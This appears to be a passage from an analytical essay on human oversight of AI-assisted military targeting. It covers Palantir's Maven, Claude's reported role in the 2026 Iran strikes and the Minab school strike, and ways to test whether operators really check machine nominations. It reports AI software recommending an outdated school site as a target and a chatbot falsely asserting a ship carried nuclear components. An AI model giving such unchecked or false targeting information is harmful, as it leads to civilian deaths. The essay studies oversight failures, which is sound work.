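The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff find, rank and assign targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps before 2026, in which about 20 people using Maven roughly matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, the software reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

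The United States and Israel began that war on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor. The first day's rate averages one target every 86 seconds or less. Each approval could take longer than that, because many people worked in parallel and staff had prepared many of the targets before the war. But a force attacking at this rate needs either a great many reviewers or very short reviews.

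It isn't clear how much of the list came from AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In that case, Claude may only have directed analysts to places that they then assessed.

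Maven's accuracy is also uncertain. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. Maven's figure dropped below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are at least two years old and measure object recognition, whereas the war's most notorious mistake involved a building that the US military had known about for years.

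### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll.

There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that US military investigators had provisionally reached this conclusion. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. By June, the US government had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

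The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation in late November, so what the public knows about the cause comes mainly from leaks. According to Egypt Independent, an official told reporters that independent investigators had submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, but that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

The leaks consistently indicate that the intelligence was out of date. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. US databases listed the compound as a military site, although walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded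 them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The role of AI is in dispute. Bloomberg's sources said staff fed the compound into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Some staff at Central Command relied on the software too much, the officials said, because they expected it to flag old records and contradictions. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

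Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said that a fixed site such as the Minab compound would have come from a list compiled over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. People would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Their account is useful evidence of normal procedure, but weaker evidence of how the military handled this target on a day when it attacked more than 1,000.

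Both accounts could be right. People had put the compound on the list, and left it there, long before the war. Maven may then have moved it from an old database to the first day's attack plan without anyone checking what the building had become. In that case the software helped a human error go uncorrected. The US military has made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials misidentified the building and their databases did not reveal the mistake.

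If staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, like an operator who assumes that an attack is lawful because the ethical governor has not blocked it. But there is also evidence that the software did give warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck the old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". That would mean they overrode a correct warning from a machine.

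These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different software or different people. All the sources are anonymous, and some may have an interest in blaming the contractor, the operators or the commanders.

How the work was organised may have mattered more than either kind of error. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation. The Defense Department had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

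David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, since nobody has reported that Maven launched or ordered the attack. But no public evidence shows what that person saw, how long they had to decide, or whether they felt able to refuse.

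Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. It might have caught the error at Minab if it had had access to the analyst's remarks from 2019 or to recent satellite images. It could also give busy staff another reason not to check the intelligence themselves.

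### The hearing in Congress and Britain's plans

On 16 September 2026, two days before Bloomberg published its investigation, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

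The Carnegie witness, Steven Feldstein, made this argument more fully to O'Connor in November. He said that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and confirm that a target was legitimate, and that mistakes would follow. Feldstein is a former State Department official, not a Maven operator, so this is informed opinion about the process rather than evidence of how long any particular review took.

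Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is a failure to check decisions afterwards, not the choice of a human or a machine to make them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. Checking afterwards comes too late for the people killed in the first mistaken strike, but it is the only way an army can learn how often its operators approve bad targets.

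Britain may soon face the same problem. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would use AI and other software to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can choose and attack targets faster. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's plans, and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. British policy calls for human involvement appropriate to the context, but without those records the ministry will have trouble judging whether that involvement works.

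### Deference, refusal and orders

One way to separate the operator's psychology from the organisation's rules is to imagine a more careful person in the same job, with the same equipment and orders.

| Case | Did people follow the machine? | Could a more careful operator have prevented the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | No. They misread or disregarded correct data | Yes. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft correctly |
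| Patriot and the Tornado | Yes | Perhaps, by waiting, against their training and at some risk to themselves |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | They readied the launchers because of a false track, and the system then fired | Only by noticing the automatic mode |
| Lavender | Reportedly, in most cases | Some of them, but not those that the rules on civilian deaths allowed |
| Minab | Disputed. They trusted the software or ignored its alerts | Yes, if anyone had the time and the task of checking the site |

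Automation bias explains the Tornado case well and may explain Minab. It does not explain the Vincennes, where better use of the computer would have saved the airliner. Telling operators to distrust their machines would therefore be bad advice. The Vincennes crew needed to read the numbers more carefully, while the Patriot crew needed information other than the software's classification. The Patriot crew's position was much like that of the participants in the experiments who deferred when they had no way to check.

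The organisation influenced decisions in all the cases, most strongly in Gaza and Minab. Commanders there set the threshold for suspicion, the acceptable number of civilian deaths, the number of targets per day or the number of people available to review them. An alert, independent-minded operator could still approve a terrible strike that met every requirement. Royakkers and van Est argue that the machine enforces the decision, but this leaves out much of the organisation's influence, because commanders had made important parts of the decision before the software produced a name or a building.

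In the F/A-18 case, Patriot was in automatic mode, so under the US definitions it was working as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In the other cases, as far as anyone has established, a person had to approve the attack. Requiring approval did not prevent those incidents, but five incidents are far too few to compare the safety of the two arrangements.

### Secret logs and missing refusals

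No army has published a log of how its operators responded to machine nominations, so outsiders cannot work out how often operators deferred to the machine. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. Officers at the first catch 49 of the 50. Officers at the second approve everything, and 49 of the 50 mistaken strikes hit empty buildings. Each headquarters then has one publicly known disaster, and reporters could easily describe the two in the same way.

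Accidents are also a biased sample, because they happen when people miss an error by the machine or in its data, or when they reject correct information. When an operator refuses a bad target nomination, there is no accident to investigate. Near misses occasionally become public. Torpey mentions that a chatbot falsely told a US special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and that the military almost boarded the ship. Nobody knows how many similar errors staff have caught quietly.

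Some accidents are much more likely than others to attract an inquiry. Allied governments demand answers when they lose a pilot, and journalists around the world investigated the deaths of more than a hundred children at a school. But a farmer killed in his lorry after being mistakenly nominated as a target might be recorded only as a dead fighter. The known cases may therefore underrepresent small errors, which could well be the most common.

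Without revealing their targets, armies could fill part of this gap by publishing how often operators reject each system's recommendations, the median review time, and the share of later investigations that found a mistake. A low rejection rate would be hard to defend if reviews took 20 seconds and investigations often found mistakes.

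## One weapon in four configurations

The systems used in war differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much any one feature mattered. It is easier with an imaginary weapon that stays the same except for the operator's role. Suppose an army can set up the drone over the road in four ways:

- A: The operator searches the road on live video and chooses a lorry. The software never proposes targets, but it can block a shot, as an ethical governor does.
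- B: The software nominates a lorry. The operator has a minute to approve or refuse and can watch the raw video.
- C: The software nominates a lorry. The operator has ten seconds and sees only a label, such as "hostile vehicle", and a confidence score. Approval takes one press of a button, but the operator must justify any refusal in writing. Without an answer, the drone holds fire.
- D: The software selects a lorry, and the drone attacks it unless the operator presses "Stop" within ten seconds. The screen shows the same label and score as in C.

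In each case the drone fires a missile that homes in on the lorry by itself. The US directive would not cover the missile if an operator guided it manually, for example with a laser.

### How each standard classifies the drone

| | US definitions (2023) | Loop | Causal taxonomy | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Semi-autonomous | In | Gate | Probably met | Can be met |
| B | Semi-autonomous | In | Gate | Probably met, if a minute is long enough | Can be met |
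| C | Semi-autonomous | In | Gate | Depends almost entirely on the software | Can be met, though hardly by the operator |
| D | Operator-supervised autonomous | On | Switch | Depends almost entirely on the software | Can be met, though hardly by the operator |

Configuration A is the easiest to classify under the US definitions because the operator both finds and chooses the lorry. B and C are semi-autonomous only if accepting a nomination counts as selecting a target, which it probably does. The definition does not distinguish between giving the operator a minute with video and giving them ten seconds with a label.

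C may well fail the directive's general requirement for appropriate human judgement. But its screen could follow the Department of Defense's specific interface rules, such as giving feedback on the system's status, without showing the lorry. The directive also calls for data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those personnel could be engineers rather than the operator.

D needs senior review, and so would a drone that could switch between all four configurations, but a drone that offered only C would not need it.

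The causal taxonomy, like the loop terms, separates D from A, B and C, because D is the only configuration in which the drone doesn't need the operator's action. It also shows that the usual roles are reversed in A, where the person makes the decision and the software can only correct it.

Baum and Laux also recognise a role missing from all four descriptions, in which people are on the loop because they set limits in advance and can revise them while the system is in service. An officer who draws up D's list of permitted targets, and changes it after seeing what the drone attacks, would qualify. But this officer controls only the general pattern of attacks and cannot step in to save a particular farmer.

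Tracking, the condition about responding to people's reasons, is the only standard in the table that separates B from C. If children are sitting in the back of the lorry, the operator in A or B has a chance of seeing them. In C and D, the children will escape the strike only if the software detects them or the operator happens to refuse for some other reason.

The tracing condition doesn't distinguish between the four configurations. A commander could satisfy it even in D if they knew how often the software was wrong, could change how the army used it, and accepted responsibility for the results. An army could fail the condition in A if nobody understood when the software would block a shot.

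### Counting the mistakes

Suppose, for illustration, that the software nominates 1,000 lorries and is wrong about 100 of them. Suppose also that operators in C approve 90 of those 100, and operators in D fail to stop 95.

The operators therefore prevent ten mistaken attacks in C and five in D, so requiring their approval instead of only allowing them a veto saves five more lorries per thousand nominations. If operators in B approved only 40 of the wrong nominations, B and C would differ by 50 mistaken attacks, ten times the difference between C and D. US policy would still put B and C in the same category.

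Even the ten wrong nominations refused in C may not show that operators were checking. Operators who refused every tenth nomination without looking would refuse 100, of which about ten would be wrong and about 90 would be genuine targets. To tell whether operators were checking, the army would also need to know how many correct nominations they refused.

A difference of five in a hundred is also hard to detect. If the army tested each configuration with 100 false nominations, results of 90 and 95 could easily be due to chance. By the usual statistical standards, it would need more than 400 false nominations per configuration to be likely to detect the difference, and more still if the same few operators made all the decisions.

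### When nobody answers

C and D differ much more when the operator is away from the console or the radio link fails, because C then holds fire and D shoots. Suppose nobody can answer 200 of the 1,000 nominations, and wrong ones are as common among these as among the rest. Then 20 of the 100 wrong nominations go unanswered.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lorries attacked if someone can always answer | 90 | 95 |
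| Wrong lorries attacked if nobody can answer 200 nominations | 72 | 96 |
| Wrong lorries attacked if nobody can ever answer | 0 | 100 |
| Genuine targets missed for lack of an answer, out of the 200 | 180 | 0 |

More generally, if *f* is the share of nominations that nobody can answer, C attacks 90(1 − *f*) wrong lorries and D attacks 95 + 5*f*. The gap is 5 + 95*f*, so it grows from five when the operator can answer every nomination to 100 when the operator can answer none. In that last case, C attacks no wrong lorries and D attacks 100.

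The last row of the table shows why a commander might still prefer D. An enemy who can jam the link can stop every attack in C, including those on 180 genuine targets. In D, jamming removes the operator's veto, but the attacks continue.

Engineers could narrow the gap by making D hold fire whenever it loses the link, but that would not help if the link worked and the operator had fallen asleep. The directive also doesn't clearly require D to hold fire when it loses the link. It requires a weapon to end an attack or ask the operator for more input if it cannot complete the attack in line with its commander's intentions, but a commander might have intended D to carry on without a link.

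C's protection also depends on when the link fails. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their connection, according to Just Security. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal, but operators had selected the final targets. If the drone over the road worked like this and the link failed just after approval, the operator in A, B or C could not call off the attack when children climbed out of the lorry.

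### What an army could test

The US categories do not separate B from C, so an army that cares about the difference has to test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. It concerns the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, but the problem is much the same.

One approach is a checklist. An auditor asks whether the operator has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. An army could tick nearly every box for C and D. The other approach is to observe people at work for a set period and see whether they detect and override wrong outputs. This provides much better evidence, but it is expensive, and results from one setting may not carry over to another.

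The Pentagon already has a suitable setting for the second approach. Its instruction on testing, *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), calls for actual operators to work through complete missions in a controlled environment so that testers can collect data on the interface. Its guidebook for tests during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists "calibrated trust" among the critical things to test. Trust is calibrated if people rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants.

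Trust matters, but the Department of Defense cannot yet measure it well. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the department's models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Accuracy figures for the software cannot substitute for such measures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and the drone's software is equally accurate in configurations B and C.

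There may also be less time for such tests. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what safeguards the Pentagon planned if the revised directive shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

### Planted false targets

Airport security provides a precedent for the most direct test. *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, describes how software at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) displays fictional guns and explosives on X-ray images of real bags during normal work. The software records whether screeners identify the threat. The TSA also sends role players through checkpoints with prohibited items.

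An army could plant false nominations in a simulator in much the same way. Planting them during real missions would be more realistic but much more dangerous. The army would have to ensure that approving a planted target could not release a missile, and an operator might mistake a real nomination for a test and let an enemy go.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes similar tests for people who supervise AI in software security. The tester plants faults, tracks how many the reviewer catches over time, and compares how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If the machine makes mistakes and the reviewer never overrides it, the reviewer is not checking its work, regardless of the official procedure.

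The easiest way to cheat is to plant obvious fakes. Operators who catch a tractor labelled as a tank may still miss the mistakes that the software really makes. Ghanem has a ratio that would expose this:

ρ = (share of the machine's own mistakes that the reviewer misses) ÷ (share of independently planted mistakes that the reviewer misses)

If operators miss 90 percent of the software's own mistakes but only 45 percent of the planted ones, ρ is 2, and the planted targets make them look far more careful than they are. A value near 1 would mean they miss both about equally often. Ghanem uses the ratio to find out whether two checks tend to fail in the same places, which an army also needs to know about a drone's software and its operator. To calculate the ratio, the army would need recordings of past nominations that it later found to be wrong.

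Operators could also refuse more often when they expect a test. Unannounced tests would help, and so would counting refusals of correct nominations. A good result may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. Operators could drift either toward the machine's recommendations or away from them, so an army would have to repeat the test. Even with repeated tests, the army should not judge people on this result alone. In 2005 GAO warned that covert tests could not comprehensively measure the performance of any one screener or airport.

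### Time per decision

Review time is easier to record than a reviewer's attention. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, and tracking how many decisions are waiting for review. The time available should be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

Ghanem's rules are stricter than the usual compromise of quick human approval. If an action is irreversible or could do serious harm, a person should approve it only when there is time for an informed review. A machine may act under supervision at a speed people cannot match, but in general only if someone can undo the action or an independent check exists. Ghanem did not write these rules for weapons, but they would seem to rule out C and D for a lethal strike on a lorry, because nobody can undo the strike and ten seconds to read a label is not enough for an informed review. B would pass only if a minute was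 long enough to examine the lorry properly.

Decisions do not always improve with more time or worsen with less. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. With a new display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An army that asked its operators how confident they were could therefore be reassured even if they were no better at catching mistakes.

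Operators could improve their recorded times by leaving one nomination open while they deal with another. A median can also hide many very hasty decisions. Cheating would be harder if the army logged how many nominations each operator had open at once and reported the fastest tenth of decisions as well as the median.

### The cost of refusing

C makes refusing more work than approving, since only a refusal requires a written explanation. An experiment could measure the effect by giving half the operators C as it is and the other half a version in which refusing also takes one press. Both groups would see the same false nominations. If the first group caught 10 of every 100 and the second caught 25, the required explanation would account for 15 mistaken attacks per 100 false nominations.

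In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp expect people to become more reluctant to override autonomous weapons as the weapons prove more accurate. They want states to encourage people to intervene when circumstances call for it. Their example is a Soviet officer who declined to report a nuclear strike that a computer had falsely detected, although the computer rated its data as highly reliable.

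But Jensen and Sharp would also penalise people whose intervention makes the outcome worse, unless they had good reason to intervene. That is fair in principle, since an operator who refuses for no reason may get soldiers killed. An operator with ten seconds to decide, however, cannot know how a superior will later judge the reasons. If wrong refusals lead to an inquiry and wrong approvals usually do not, approving is safer for the operator's career.

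An army could make the burden equal by requiring the same short explanation for approving and refusing. It could also easily undermine this, for instance by having the software fill in the explanation for approvals. Or it could abolish the form and have a commander telephone everyone who refuses. Official records would not show that pressure, and if operators were too afraid to refuse, the army could truthfully report that it had never punished a refusal.

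### A judgement before the advice

Ghanem would require anyone authorising a machine's action to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's advice, as participants did in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues. The organisation would record what share of decisions included a prior judgement and how often that judgement differed from the machine's.

B could adopt this rule, since its operator has the video. C's operator has nothing to judge until the label appears, so C could adopt it only if the army added video and allowed more time, which would make C very similar to B.

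Operators might soon learn that the software has nominated every lorry they see, and start writing "hostile" each time, which would make the records worthless despite being complete. Mixing in lorries that the software had not nominated would reveal this habit, though it would also take up operators' time.

A second person could provide another independent judgement. The article of the AI Act that Langer and colleagues discuss requires this for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

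For the drone, the benefit of a second operator would depend heavily on how good each operator's check was. In the illustrative figures, one operator in C approves 90 of the 100 wrong nominations. If a second operator independently makes the same proportion of mistakes, the pair will approve 81. In B, one operator approves 40, and the pair will approve 16. Those are the best cases, since two people looking at the same screen will often make the same mistake. If the second operator sees that the first has approved and simply agrees, the numbers remain 90 and 40.
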